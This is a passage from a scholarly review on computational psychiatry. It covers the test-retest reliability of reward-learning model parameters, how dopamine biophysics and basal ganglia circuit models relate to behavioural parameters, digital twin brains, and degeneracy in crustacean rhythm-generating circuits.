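### Five tasks and 548 people

Pike, Board and colleagues (2026) ran the most complete test of the other three questions in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*. They recruited 548 adults online in Britain, who did five tasks and a set of mental health questionnaires in about 70 minutes. Two weeks later, 115 of them did everything again. The researchers compared five models for each task and kept the best one.

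| Task | What people did | Parameters in the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Four doors | Chose 200 times among doors whose chances of a gain and of a loss drifted | Learning rates and forgetting for gains and losses, β |
| Effort | Accepted or refused 64 offers of points for sorting digits into odd and even | Reward sensitivity, effort sensitivity, accept bias |
| Exploration | Chose 300 times between slot machines with fixed or variable payouts | Weights on differences in value and in uncertainty |
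| Gambling | Chose 45 times between a sure amount and an even gamble | Loss aversion, risk aversion for gains and for losses, β |
| Reward bias | Judged 100 times which way dots were moving, with one answer rewarded more often | Learning rate, reward sensitivity, instruction sensitivity, starting value |

Pike and colleagues simulated choices from each person's fitted parameters and fitted the model again. Most parameters were recovered well, correlating with their original values at above 0.75. The clear exception was reward sensitivity in the reward bias task, at 0.46. That task is a version of the mouth task, in which Huys and colleagues linked low reward sensitivity to anhedonia. The two versions differ because Pike's participants knew in advance which answer paid better, but the poor recovery is another reason for caution about the conflicting findings on anhedonia.

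Recovery is also a lenient test. Simulated people follow the model exactly, and they don't get bored or change strategy halfway through.

When the researchers fitted the two sessions separately, the parameters' average test-retest reliability was 0.43. Fitting both sessions in one model raised it to 0.64. The abstract describes reliability as good to excellent, which fits only the higher figure. Three of the four reward bias parameters had an estimated reliability of zero with either method.

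Agreement between tasks was poor. Learning rates from the two tasks that measured them were unrelated. The parameters that resemble β agreed somewhat better, but their strongest correlation was only 0.23, or 0.35 when a single model covered both tasks. When Pike and colleagues looked for clusters, they found that grouping the parameters by task described the retest data better than grouping them by what they were supposed to measure, although neither grouping fitted well.

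Measurement error weakens correlations, but probably not enough to explain this. The observed correlation is roughly the true correlation times the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If both reliabilities were 0.43, two measures of the same trait would still correlate at about 0.43. The correlation should be even higher within a single session, because a person's mood that day affects both tasks.

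The links with symptoms were even weaker. People with more anxiety and low mood were slightly less sensitive to reward in the effort task (r = −0.10), but scores on a standard depression questionnaire did not reliably predict reward sensitivity. Apathy was unrelated to reward sensitivity in the same task. Lower motivation went with lower reward sensitivity in the reward bias task (also r = −0.10), but this link disappeared when the model accounted for uncertainty in the estimates. A correlation of 0.1 explains 1% of the variation between people. But most participants had few symptoms, so the study could have missed differences that appear only in people who are ill.

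### The same name in different tasks

Pike and colleagues had little evidence on learning rates, since one of their two tasks measured them badly. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, provide more. They gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning tasks in one session:

- Participants learned which flower each of four butterflies preferred, from feedback that was misleading 30% of the time. The average learning rate for good outcomes was 0.22.
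- Participants looked for a coin in one of two boxes. The correct box held a coin 75% of the time, and it changed without warning. The average was 0.77.
- Participants learned which of three buttons went with each picture, from feedback that was always right. The average was 0.07, probably in part because this task's model had a separate working memory component that could do the fast learning.

Parameter values differed more between tasks than between people doing the same task. A person's rank on the butterfly task weakly predicted their rank on each of the other two tasks, but ranks on the box and button tasks, which had the least in common, did not predict each other.

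With age, learning rates for bad outcomes fell until about 13 to 15 and then rose in the box task, but rose until early adulthood in the button task. The tasks reward different behaviour. An empty box may just be bad luck, so it is better not to overreact to one, whereas a bad outcome from a button always means it was the wrong choice.

Eckstein and colleagues checked whether noisy estimates could explain these differences by simulating people who used the same parameters in all three tasks and fitting the simulated choices in the same way. The simulated people's estimated parameters agreed across tasks, and real people's agreed significantly less for most parameters and pairs of tasks.

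We would expect this if people adjust their learning rate to their surroundings, as the rat with the sugar trough should. Saying that "this patient's learning rate is 0.3" therefore means little without naming the task and the model. If there is a stable trait, it may be how well a person adjusts their learning rate.

### Why estimates of stability differ

Two people can get different scores because they differ in a lasting way, because one of them is having an unusual day, or because the task gave too few choices to estimate the parameter well. In the simplest case, the reliability of scores from separately fitted sessions is

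ICC = S / (S + C + E)

where S is the variance due to lasting differences, C is the variance due to real change from session to session, and E is the variance due to estimation error. Katahira, Oba and Toyama (2024), in *Does the reliability of computational models truly improve with hierarchical modeling?*, point out that a model fitted to both sessions at once estimates something else. It tries to remove the estimation error and report how strongly the true values correlate, which is closer to S/(S + C).

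If S is 0.6, C is 0.15 and E is 0.25, separate fitting gives a reliability of 0.6 and joint fitting gives 0.6/0.75, or 0.8, for the same people making the same choices. The 0.8 is a better guide to how stable people are, and the 0.6 is a better guide to how far one can trust a score from a single session. Much of the rise from 0.43 to 0.64 in Pike and colleagues' data probably has the same cause.

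Four other studies show how widely the results vary. Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023), in *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, tested 50 healthy people on a four-option task like the one with the doors. Schaaf and colleagues retested 69 people on a task with fixed odds and 47 on one where the better option changed. Neuser and colleagues released a game in which players look for the more effective of two medicines, and analysed 9,729 runs by 384 players. Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, had about 100 people decide whether to press a key to repair each robot or leave it alone.

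In each pair below, the first figure is an ICC from separate fitting and the second is a correlation from joint fitting. A dash means the study did not report that figure.

| Study and task | Time between tests | Learning rate for gains | Reward sensitivity or β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mkrtchian and colleagues, four options | 2 weeks | 0.60, 0.71 | 0.52, 0.68 |
| Schaaf and colleagues, fixed odds | 5 weeks | 0.19, 0.15 | 0.47, 0.44 |
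| Schaaf and colleagues, changing odds | 5 weeks | about 0, 0.02 | 0.53, 0.59 |
| Neuser and colleagues, medicines | 2 hours or more | 0.23, – | 0.33, – |
| Zorowitz and colleagues, original robots | 3 to 28 days | –, 0.40 | –, 0.90 |
| Zorowitz and colleagues, redesigned robots | 3 to 14 days | –, 0.85 | –, 0.98 |

The medicine game had low reliability even though it allowed runs two hours apart, so the time between tests doesn't explain the pattern. Its parameters were about as stable as players' ratings of their alertness, happiness and stress. By contrast, most personality scores in Schaaf and colleagues' sample had a reliability of at least 0.67 over five weeks.

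Schaaf and colleagues' results also show that good parameter recovery does not guarantee good test-retest reliability. In simulations where each person's parameters stayed fixed, the same fitting methods gave moderate to good reliability for learning rates and β. Real people's learning rates were much less stable, so the researchers conclude that the people had changed. They also suggest that some people may have switched strategy, for instance by settling on one option and no longer learning. If the model doesn't include such a switch, the change in strategy would appear as a change in learning rate.

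Practice is one reason a person's estimates change between sessions. In the original robot task, participants chose correctly on 85% of trials in the first session and almost always after that. Reward sensitivity nearly tripled within three days, while the learning rate for rewards fell. Some participants had apparently noticed that each robot to repair came with a similar one to leave alone, so they could work out the answers by elimination. In the medicine game, too, scores became more typical of the individual player only after about seven runs.

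Mood may also affect the parameters. Participants who felt more stressed learned faster from losses in the fixed-odds task, but not in the changing-odds task. *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition* followed people through seven tasks for 12 weeks and found that many parameters varied with practice and mood. Some apparent unreliability is therefore real change, which a single session can't reveal.

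Diet or drugs could also affect repeat measurements. In *Catecholamine precursor modulation of human exploration*, volunteers did a task with and without a supplement of tyrosine, which the body uses to make dopamine and noradrenaline. Their β values in the two conditions were uncorrelated (−0.02), while a measure of the tendency to repeat choices correlated at 0.65. The supplement may have changed β by different amounts in different people, but showing that β is normally more stable would require comparing two sessions without it.

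### How large a change can one person's scores reveal?

An ICC of 0.6 counts as fair to good in this literature. For one person, it is not very informative. The standard error of a single score is

√(1 − 0.6) = 0.63

in units of the standard deviation of scores across people. The difference between two scores contains two such errors, so its standard error is √2 × 0.63, or 0.89. For the difference to be significant at the 95% level, it must be at least 1.96 × 0.89, or about 1.75 standard deviations. A patient who started out exactly average would have to move past 96% of the population.

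| ICC | Standard error of one score | Smallest detectable change, one test before and one after | Four tests before and four after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 2.48 | 1.24 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 2.15 | 1.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 1.75 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.44 |

Averaging four sessions halves the threshold. The averages also vary less between people than single scores do, so at an ICC of 0.6 the threshold is about 1.05 standard deviations of the averages.

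These changes are large compared with the effects of drugs. The meta-analysis of drug studies put dopamine's effect on reward learning at 0.26 standard deviations. At an ICC of 0.6, confirming a change of that size in one patient would take about 46 sessions before the drug and 46 after. A trial that tested 93 people once before and once after would have an 80% chance of detecting the same average change, so an unreliable parameter can still be useful in research on groups.

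The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Errors are roughly normal, equally large for everyone and independent between sessions. Learning rates strain this assumption because they can't go below 0 or above 1, and because people who choose randomly have larger errors.
- Practice has no effect, or has the same effect on everyone so that researchers can subtract it.
- The patient resembles the people who supplied the ICC. The same task has a lower ICC in a group of similar people than in a varied group, even if its errors are the same size.
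- Ordinary day-to-day variation counts as error. A change that exceeds the threshold is then unlikely to be a bad day, but it could still have a cause other than the drug.

Parameters can also be judged by how well they predict later choices. Mkrtchian and colleagues used each person's parameters from the first session to predict their choices two weeks later. In the four-option task, the model assigned an average probability of 42% to the choices people made, compared with 25% for guessing. But the group's average parameters did about as well, so using each person's own parameters did not detectably improve the predictions.

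The same people also did a gambling task, where their own parameters predicted their choices better than the group average did. Risk aversion had an ICC of 0.78 and loss aversion 0.68, both higher than that of any parameter in the four-option task. The gambling task stated the odds, so it required no learning, which may be why its results were more repeatable.

### What improves the measurements

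The gambling task was also adaptive. A first round of 90 choices estimated the point where each person was indifferent between gambling and playing safe, and the second round offered choices close to that point, which are more informative than obvious ones. In a softmax model, an offer that someone accepts 95% of the time provides only about a fifth as much information about their indifference point as one they accept half the time. Earlier studies that Mkrtchian and colleagues cite found reliabilities of roughly 0.25 to 0.61 for loss aversion, though those studies differed in other ways too.

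Longer testing also helps, up to a point. Benrimoh, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Barriers and solutions to the adoption of translational tools for computational psychiatry*, note that recent tasks take 15 to 40 minutes each, which is already a burden in a large study. They recommend using simulations to find out how many trials a task needs. Results from the medicine game suggest discarding the first few sessions, which would take even more of patients' time.

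Zorowitz and colleagues instead redesigned their task to reduce the effects of practice. They used 24 robots instead of eight, showed each one only 8 to 12 times, and removed the predictable pairs. The reliability of the learning rate for rewards rose from 0.40 to 0.85. But with so few showings of each robot, people stay in the early part of learning, where α and σ trade off. Over the sessions, sensitivity to punishment rose while the learning rate for punishment fell, which could reflect this trade-off. If the fitting procedure resolves the trade-off in the same way each time, both estimates will be repeatable even if neither is right.

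Response times could help measure the parameters because someone who picks an option quickly probably sees a bigger difference between the options than someone who hesitates. Zorowitz and colleagues cite studies in which adding response times made learning parameters more precise and reliable, but did not try it themselves. Pike and colleagues suggest that a similar method might rescue the reward bias task.

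Joint models raised the reliability estimates in Mkrtchian and colleagues' study but made little difference in Schaaf and colleagues'. *Enhancing the Psychometric Properties of the Iowa Gambling Task*, a study of a card game with good and bad decks, found a substantial improvement only when a joint model was combined with a better account of how each person learns.

*Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility* warns that researchers will overestimate reliability if they extract one best estimate per session from a joint model and then correlate those estimates, because the model has already used each session to adjust the estimate for the other. Keeping the whole range of plausible values for each person avoids this problem.

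The most common improvement is hierarchical fitting, which estimates the group's distribution along with each person's parameters and uses that distribution to stabilize the individual estimates. In Schaaf and colleagues' fixed-odds task, it raised the ICC of β from 0.08 to 0.42 in the simpler of their two best models, and the ICC of the learning rate for gains from 0.12 to 0.22. *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts* reports mostly good to excellent reliability for a task with changing odds, with the highest figures from models that pooled data across both people and sessions.

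Hierarchical fitting works by shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards the group average. In the simplest case,

fitted value = group average + w × (raw estimate − group average)

where w = S/(S + E). Noisy data give a large E and a small w, so the less a person's choices reveal, the closer the fitted value is to the average. This reduces the typical error across the group, but it can mislead about an individual.

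Katahira and colleagues simulated a group in which half the people gave precise data and half gave noisy data, as inattentive participants might. With a standard deviation of 1 between people and standard errors of 0.5 and 2, w is 0.8 for the precise half and 0.2 for the noisy half. Fitting each person alone gave a correlation of 0.41 between sessions, and hierarchical fitting gave 0.66. The correlation was higher because shrinkage moved the noisy participants close to the average in both sessions, which reduced their influence on it. It did not make them easier to measure. If everyone's data are equally noisy, shrinkage multiplies everyone's difference from the average by the same w and leaves the correlation unchanged.

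If an attentive patient and an inattentive patient are both two standard deviations below average, then with these weights the attentive patient's fitted value will average −1.6 and the inattentive patient's −0.4, which looks almost normal. If treatment brings both halfway back to average, a true improvement of 1, their fitted values will rise by only 0.8 and 0.2. The inattentive patient will seem mildly affected and unresponsive to treatment, mainly because of poor data.

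A patient's fitted value also depends on who else was in the study, because a different group would pull it towards a different average. If researchers fitted an emulated person and the original with the same group, both values would be pulled towards the same average. After a short test, the values could be similar mainly because there was too little data to move either one far from that average.

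## Can a parameter of behaviour be traced to cells, receptors and transporters?

A doctor could not infer what is unusual about a patient's cells from a learning rate alone, even if it were perfectly repeatable. A slow dopamine transporter, for example, can affect choices only by changing the concentration of dopamine. That concentration affects how many receptors dopamine occupies, which in turn affects how the neurons with those receptors fire and learn. To trace a choice to the transporter, researchers need a model of every step in between. The steps up to receptor binding follow well-understood chemistry, but models of the later steps depend more on assumptions.

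### From a nerve impulse to an action

The table follows dopamine through these steps. Its last column gives the part of the behavioural models that each step is thought to affect.

| Step | Biophysical parameters | What it is thought to affect |
|---|---|---|
| Firing | Background rate, rate during bursts | Dopamine balance (D) or average reward rate from the background; prediction error (δ) from bursts |
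| Release | Chance of release per impulse, molecules per release | The size of both signals |
| Diffusion | Speed of spread, spacing of release sites | Nothing in most models, which send the same δ everywhere |
| Reuptake | Top speed of the transporters (Vmax), concentration at which they reach half of it (Km) | D and the learning rate (α) |
| Binding | Affinity, speed of unbinding | Benefits and learning from gains (D1); costs and learning from disappointments (D2) |
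| Excitability | Change in a striatal neuron's firing per occupied receptor | D and the inverse temperature (β) |
| Plasticity | Change in connection strength when dopamine follows activity | α, and through it the learned weights |
| Pathway balance | Activity of the direct and indirect pathways for each action | How strongly the agent prefers one action, and how long it deliberates |

At equilibrium, the fraction of receptors that dopamine occupies is

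C/(C + K)

where C is the concentration of dopamine and K is the concentration that fills half the receptors. Ejdrup and colleagues set K to 1,000 nanomolar (nM) for D1 receptors and 7 nM for D2 receptors. In their simulated dorsal striatum, dopamine averaged about 10 nM. At that level it occupies 10/1,010, or 1%, of D1 receptors and 10/17, or 59%, of D2 receptors.

According to *Computational models of dopamine release measured by fast scan cyclic voltammetry*, bursts can briefly push dopamine into the micromolar range. At 1,000 nM, the formula gives 50% occupancy for D1 and 99% for D2. D1 receptors therefore have the most room to respond to a rise in dopamine, while D2 receptors can also respond to a fall. This is the usual argument for modelling D1 neurons as learning from gains and D2 neurons as learning from disappointments.

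But binding takes time, and *Dopamine release, diffusion and uptake* criticises models that ignore this by converting concentration directly into occupancy. In Ejdrup and colleagues' simulation, dopamine leaves D2 receptors at a rate of 0.2 per second. If all dopamine vanished, the occupancy after t seconds would be its starting value times e^(−0.2t). After one second, 82% of the bound receptors would still be occupied, whereas the equilibrium formula would predict none. This slow unbinding explains why a one-second pause in firing lowered D2 occupancy only slightly in the simulation.

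The published values of K are also uncertain. *A mathematical model for the role of dopamine-D2 self-regulation* reports that measurements of dopamine binding to D2 receptors differ by up to a hundredfold between experiments, and cites an earlier model that used a K of 25 nM. With that value, 10 nM of dopamine would occupy 29% of D2 receptors instead of 59%. *Model-based parametric study of frontostriatal abnormalities in schizophrenia patients* lists five estimates of resting occupancy from scans of healthy people, which range from 12% to 45% and average 24%. Ejdrup and colleagues' simulation gave 55% for the dorsal striatum and about 80% for the ventral striatum. So even resting occupancy, the simplest case chemically, is uncertain by a factor of two or more.

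### One transporter, two signals

Reuptake shows how a single biophysical change can affect the background and the bursts differently. The transporters remove dopamine at a rate of Vmax × C/(Km + C). If neurons release it at a steady rate S, the background settles where release equals removal:

C = S × Km/(Vmax − S)

Véronneau-Veilleux, Robaey and colleagues (2022), in *A mechanistic model of ADHD as resulting from dopamine phasic/tonic imbalance*, included this process in a model that also simulates learning and choice. They set S to 142 nM per second, Km to 150 nM and Vmax to 1,200 nM per second, which gives a background of 20 nM. Raising Vmax by half, to 1,800 nM per second, lowers the background to 13 nM.

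A burst in this model lasts 50 milliseconds, so the transporters remove little of the dopamine before it peaks. If the amount released stayed the same, the faster transporters would lower the background by 36% but the peak by only about 14%. In Ejdrup and colleagues' simulation, reuptake also affects the background more than the peaks. Varying Vmax by 50% in either direction changed the background by 38 nM in the ventral striatum and by 11 nM in the dorsal striatum.

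In Véronneau-Veilleux and colleagues' model, faster reuptake makes dopamine bursts larger. Dopamine neurons have autoreceptors, which reduce dopamine release when dopamine binds to them. Faster reuptake lowers the background dopamine level, so fewer autoreceptors are occupied and the next burst releases nearly twice as much dopamine. The table applies the occupancy formula to the model's concentrations, using its K values of 1,000 nM for D1 and 10 nM for D2.

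| | Normal reuptake | Faster reuptake |
|---|---|---|
| Background dopamine | 20 nM | 13 nM |
| Peak of a burst | about 80 nM | about 120 nM |
| D1 occupancy, background to peak | 2% to 7% | 1% to 11% |
| D2 occupancy, background to peak | 67% to 89% | 57% to 92% |

The D2 peaks are too high, because the formula ignores the time that binding takes.

Véronneau-Veilleux and colleagues tested a theory that attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) combines low background dopamine with large bursts. They trained ten simulated people with each transporter speed to match four stimuli to four actions. In a later test, the normal group was always right, and its reaction times averaged 148 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 5. The fast-reuptake group was right 78% of the time, and its reaction times averaged 166 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 57. A mixture of quick and very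 slow responses is typical of ADHD, and an earlier model in which both background and bursts were low had failed to reproduce it.

Altering one transporter parameter changed learning, accuracy and the spread of reaction times. But the researchers had to assume how dopamine affects learning. They made each change in connection strength proportional to the dopamine burst's rise divided by the background level. This ratio was about 3 in the normal group and 8.3 in the group with faster reuptake, so faster reuptake made learning 2.8 times as fast. If learning depended on the rise alone, it would have been only 1.8 times as fast. The simulation shows that the theory could work, but its predictions depend on a learning rule that nobody has yet established in real neurons.

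### How a circuit selects and learns

The next steps turn activity in the striatum into an action. Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave published an influential model of these steps in 2001, and *Making decisions in the dark basement of the brain* (Humphries and Gurney, 2021) looks back at it. In the model, each possible action has its own channel through the basal ganglia, and the channel's activity represents how urgent or attractive the action is. Striatal neurons inhibit only their own channel's output, while the subthalamic nucleus excites the output of every channel. The output nuclei block actions, so the circuit selects the action whose channel has the lowest output.

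A simplified version shows how the circuit switches between actions. Each channel's output is half the total strength of all the actions, minus the strength of its own action, and an action goes ahead if its output is below 0.1. With two actions of strength 0.7 and 0.3, the outputs are −0.2 and 0.2, so the first goes ahead. If a third action of strength 0.9 then appears, the outputs become 0.25, 0.65 and 0.05, so the first action stops and the third goes ahead.

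Dopamine has its usual opposite effects on the model's D1 and D2 neurons. The original version represented each group of neurons by its overall activity, but later versions simulate individual spiking neurons. One uses hundreds of neurons per nucleus, and another selects actions in Spaun, a simulated brain of 2.5 million neurons that performs cognitive tasks. Humphries and Gurney acknowledge that the 2001 model was flawed from the start and judge it by how useful it has been to later work.

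Michael Frank's neural networks have a similar layout and add learning. *A cholinergic feedback circuit to regulate striatal population uncertainty* (Franklin and Frank, 2015) describes the basic version. Each action has "go" and "no-go" units, and the network favours the action with the largest difference between them. As in OpAL, which condenses the network into a few equations, dopamine affects both choice and learning. It determines which units are active after an outcome, and therefore which connections change.

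Franklin and Frank then added striatal neurons that release acetylcholine. These neurons normally fire steadily but pause for a few hundred milliseconds around an outcome, and the pause lets dopamine change the connections. They varied the length of the pause while the network learned which of two responses was rewarded 80% of the time and then had to relearn after the odds switched. Networks with long pauses became more accurate before the switch but adapted to it more slowly than networks with short pauses, which continued to make more mistakes.

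This fits Doya's pairing of acetylcholine with the learning rate only loosely. Pause length made little difference to how quickly the networks first learned the task. Long pauses made choices more consistent, as a high β would, and then slowed relearning, as a low α would. In the full model, the pause also depends on the network's uncertainty, so the effective learning rate changes during the task. A single fixed α fitted to this network's choices would reflect dopamine, acetylcholine and the uncertainty the task had produced in the network.

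### Fitting a behavioural model to a simulated circuit

Researchers can study this mixing directly in a simulated circuit because, unlike in a real brain, they know exactly what they changed. They record the circuit's choices and response times as they would a participant's, fit a behavioural model to them and see which fitted parameters change when they alter the circuit.

Most of this work uses the drift diffusion model, in which evidence for one option over another accumulates noisily until it reaches a boundary. The drift rate v is the average speed of accumulation, and a is the distance between the two boundaries. If accumulation starts halfway between them and the noise has a standard size of 1, then

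P(better option) = 1/[1 + exp(−av)]

average decision time = (a/2v) × tanh(av/2)

The first equation has the same form as the softmax rule for two options, 1/[1 + exp(−β × difference in Q)]. If the drift rate is m times the difference in Q, the two rules match when β = am. A higher β can therefore mean that the agent requires more evidence or that values drive its decisions more strongly.

| Drift rate v | Boundary separation a | Chance of choosing the better option | Average decision time |
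|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.76 s |
| 2 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.48 s |
| 1 | 4 | 0.98 | 1.93 s |

The last two agents choose identically, but one takes four times as long. A study that ignored response times would report the same β for both.

Dunovan, Vich and colleagues (2019), in *Reward-driven changes in striatal pathway competition shape evidence evaluation in decision-making*, applied the method to a spiking network with two actions. They first used a smaller network to simulate how dopamine would change the connections from the cortex if the better action was rewarded 65%, 75% or 85% of the time. They then put the resulting connection strengths for D1 neurons into the full network, left those for D2 neurons unchanged and ran 2,500 trials for each case. The network chose the better action 64%, 85% and 100% of the time, and its average response time fell slightly, from 477 to 460 milliseconds.

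The drift rate followed the difference in D1 activity between the two actions, and boundary height followed total D2 activity. The drift result is more convincing because the researchers manipulated the D1 connections directly. Total D2 activity varied only a little between the three cases, so its link to the boundary rests on natural variation between trials. That link is at least compatible with an earlier study by Ratcliff and Frank, which tied the boundary to the subthalamic nucleus, part of the indirect pathway.

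The D2 neurons for the better action also became more active, although their connections from the cortex had not changed. Stronger D1 activity had released the thalamus from inhibition. The thalamus excites striatal neurons of both types, so a change in one pathway affects the other through this loop.

Vich, Clapp and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying control ensembles for information processing within the cortico-basal ganglia-thalamic circuit*, varied much more of the network. They drew 300 combinations of 16 connection strengths, kept within ranges that gave realistic firing rates, and simulated 300 choices with each. They then looked for combinations of circuit properties that best predicted combinations of fitted parameters. They found three:

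- Responsiveness is how soon the network starts weighing the evidence. It depended on overall activity in the direct pathway and in the connections between cortex and thalamus.
- Pliancy is how much evidence the network needs before it commits itself. It depended mostly on overall activity in the indirect pathway.
- Choice is how strongly the network leans towards one option. It depended on differences between the two actions' channels, in both pathways.

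Three later papers that use 300 configurations of such a network report the same three combinations. The latest, *Learning reweights the decision dynamics of cortico-basal ganglia-thalamic pathways*, uses them to follow the circuit moment by moment through a decision. The agreement shows that the method is stable, but it isn't independent evidence about brains, because the papers share a modelling approach and largely the same network.

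Evidence from people is more limited. *Competing neural representations of choice shape evidence accumulation in humans* describes an experiment in which the more rewarding option occasionally changed. After a change, people's drift rate fell and their boundary sometimes rose, so they became slower and more exploratory. The circuit models were built to explain this kind of shift, but fitting the same two parameters to people's behaviour can't show that the D1 and D2 pathways caused it.

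### Why causes and parameters do not pair off

One type of cell can influence several parameters. The optogenetic experiments that OpAL reproduces showed that D1 neurons affect both learning and choice, depending on when they are active. Vich and colleagues cite another experiment, in which stimulating D1 neurons made mice move faster towards a goal and stimulating D2 neurons slowed them down. A drug that acts on these cells for hours can therefore change learning, choice and vigour together. A D2 drug can also have opposite effects at different doses, because it acts on autoreceptors as well.

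A single parameter can also have several causes. *D1- and D2-like receptors differentially mediate the effects of dopaminergic transmission* tested this in monkeys with drugs that blocked a measured 50% or 80% of D1 or D2 receptors, so the two types could be compared at the same level of blockade. Blocking either type made the monkeys discount delayed rewards more steeply, but only D2 blockade made them discount rewards more steeply for the work involved. Steep delay discounting could therefore come from reduced signalling at either receptor, apart from any contribution of serotonin. The study used only a few animals, but the effects grew consistently with the dose.

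Vich and colleagues varied 16 connection strengths but fitted only four behavioural parameters, so the two sets also cannot match one to one, and many different combinations of strengths must give nearly the same behaviour. Tracing a behavioural parameter to its cause therefore requires evidence from outside the task, such as receptor measurements or the effect of a drug. Response times help, as the drift diffusion model shows, but they add only a few numbers.

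### Digital twins

Several groups have recently built "digital twin brains", models that are each fitted to one person's brain scans. If a twin could predict that person's choices from the properties of their brain, it might fully link biology to behaviour.

Takahashi, Soda and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin Brain*, built digital twins of 228 people, 139 of whom had a psychiatric disorder. Scans of each person at rest showed how closely activity in different brain regions rises and falls together. One artificial neural network converted this pattern into the settings of a second network, which then did the same two tasks as the person, judging emotional faces and the Stroop test of attention. The researchers trained the system on the first half of each person's session and tested it on the second half.

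The twins matched 94% of choices in the face task and 90% in the Stroop test. But the participants got about 97% of the faces right, so a program that always gave the correct answer would have matched more of their choices than the twins did. The twins' reaction times are better evidence, as they correlated with those of the real people at 0.85 to 0.90. For people whose behaviour the system had never seen, the correlation dropped to about 0.4, which accounts for around 16% of the differences between people. Much of the original accuracy therefore came from the system having already seen how fast each person responded, and it may have used the scan mainly to identify them.

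Takahashi and colleagues also searched for changes to the twins that would speed up their reactions or weaken the response of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. The changes worked in most twins, by widely varying amounts, but the researchers didn't test them in people. The networks contain no receptors or ion channels, so they can't represent a dopamine drug. Neither task measures how people weigh reward against effort, delay or risk. Takahashi plans to add biological data such as PET scans, which can measure receptors, in a current project described in Brain/MINDS's *A Digital Twin Brain for Simulating Mental Disorder Treatments*.

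Other twins simulate neurons. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes a simulation of the whole human brain, which its builders adjusted until its activity resembled one person's scan during a picture-rating task. They then used a regression to predict the person's ratings from the simulated activity, and the predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.66. The simulated neurons did not produce the ratings themselves, and since the builders had fitted the activity to the scan, a regression on the scan alone might have done as well. More accurate anatomy would not remove this problem. Fabbrizzi, Amato and colleagues (2026), in *A digital twin approach for simultaneous reconstruction of brain anatomy and dynamics*, combine a detailed reconstruction of a brain's structure with a biophysical model and reproduce whole-brain activity, but this doesn't show that the model has the right causes.

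*Digital Twin Brain simulation and manipulation of a functional brain network* (2026) comes closest to testing a mechanism. Changing the strength of excitatory and inhibitory synapses in individual digital twins had effects on a brain network that differed from person to person. The twins' responses predicted how people's symptoms later developed. Scans from a separate drug study also confirmed a prediction that the drug's effect would depend on the network's state beforehand.

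That is better evidence than a close fit, because the drug data were independent of the twins. But many systems respond less when already near a limit, so a simpler model might have made the same prediction. The twins also link synapses to network activity and symptoms, not to a behavioural parameter such as reward sensitivity or the discount factor.

So far these studies mostly reproduce data. To show that a model had captured a mechanism, researchers could fit it to behaviour without a drug, change only the quantity that the drug is known to change, and predict the new choices. The monkey experiment could provide this test because it measured both receptor blockade and discounting. A model fitted to the undrugged animals should predict that work lowers the value of a reward more when 80% of D2 receptors are blocked, but not when 80% of D1 receptors are blocked.

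## Can different circuits produce the same behaviour and hide an error?

A model can reproduce a person's ordinary choices with the wrong parameters, and so could a brain emulation. Biologists call it degeneracy when different underlying configurations produce the same function. Some fitted parameters offset each other so exactly that choices in a task cannot determine their separate values. Degenerate circuits, however, differ physically, so heat, a drug or an injury can make them behave differently.

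The clearest evidence comes from crabs and lobsters. A circuit in their stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of neurons that drives the stomach muscles, produces the pyloric rhythm. In this rhythm, three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order, which repeats about every 1.5 seconds in lobsters. The circuit has few neurons, and researchers know how they connect and can tell directly from a recording whether the rhythm is normal.

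### Twenty million versions of one circuit

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) reduced this circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from zero to a level that almost fixes the voltage of the receiving cell. They also made five or six versions of each neuron with different ion channels, the proteins that let charged atoms cross the cell membrane. They simulated all 20,250,000 possible circuits.

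About 4 million of the circuits (20%) fired in the right order. For a stricter test, the researchers measured 15 features of the rhythm in 99 lobsters, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. A circuit passed if every feature was within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average, and 452,516 (2.2%) did.

The circuits that passed included all 150 combinations of the three neurons. Six of the seven synapses occurred at every strength tested, from 0 to 100 nanosiemens (a unit of conductance). The seventh, from the second group of neurons to the third, exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of these circuits. Prinz and colleagues then looked for circuits that matched a chosen one to within 10% on all 15 features. In these matches, most synapses still varied over the full range.

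Almost 98% of the circuits failed the strict test, so the strengths clearly matter, but mainly in combination. Some parameters also matter more than others. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* later reported simulations in which the rhythm tolerated errors in synapses better than errors in the neurons' own channels. This makes it harder to build an emulation from electron microscope images, which show synapses much better than channels.

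Simulations alone can't show that real animals vary this much. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues questioned whether a database of models can settle the question at all. Measurements have since confirmed that animals vary, although over a narrower range than in the simulations. Marder (2023) reports in *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* that any given parameter varies two- to sixfold between animals. Prinz and colleagues point out that real circuits must also keep working when neuromodulators change them, which could rule out some of the model circuits.

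### Why an average can fail

Modelers often measure a quantity in several animals and use the average. Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002), in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, showed how this can go wrong. They built 2,000 model neurons with random channel densities and picked out the 164 that fired exactly one spike in each burst. The table gives the sodium and potassium conductances for three of these neurons and for one built from the averages of all 164.

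| Neuron | Sodium | Potassium (delayed rectifier) | Spikes per burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 400 | 20 | 1 |
| Second example | 50 | 20 | 1 |
| Third example | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Average of all 164 | 283 | 38 | 3 |

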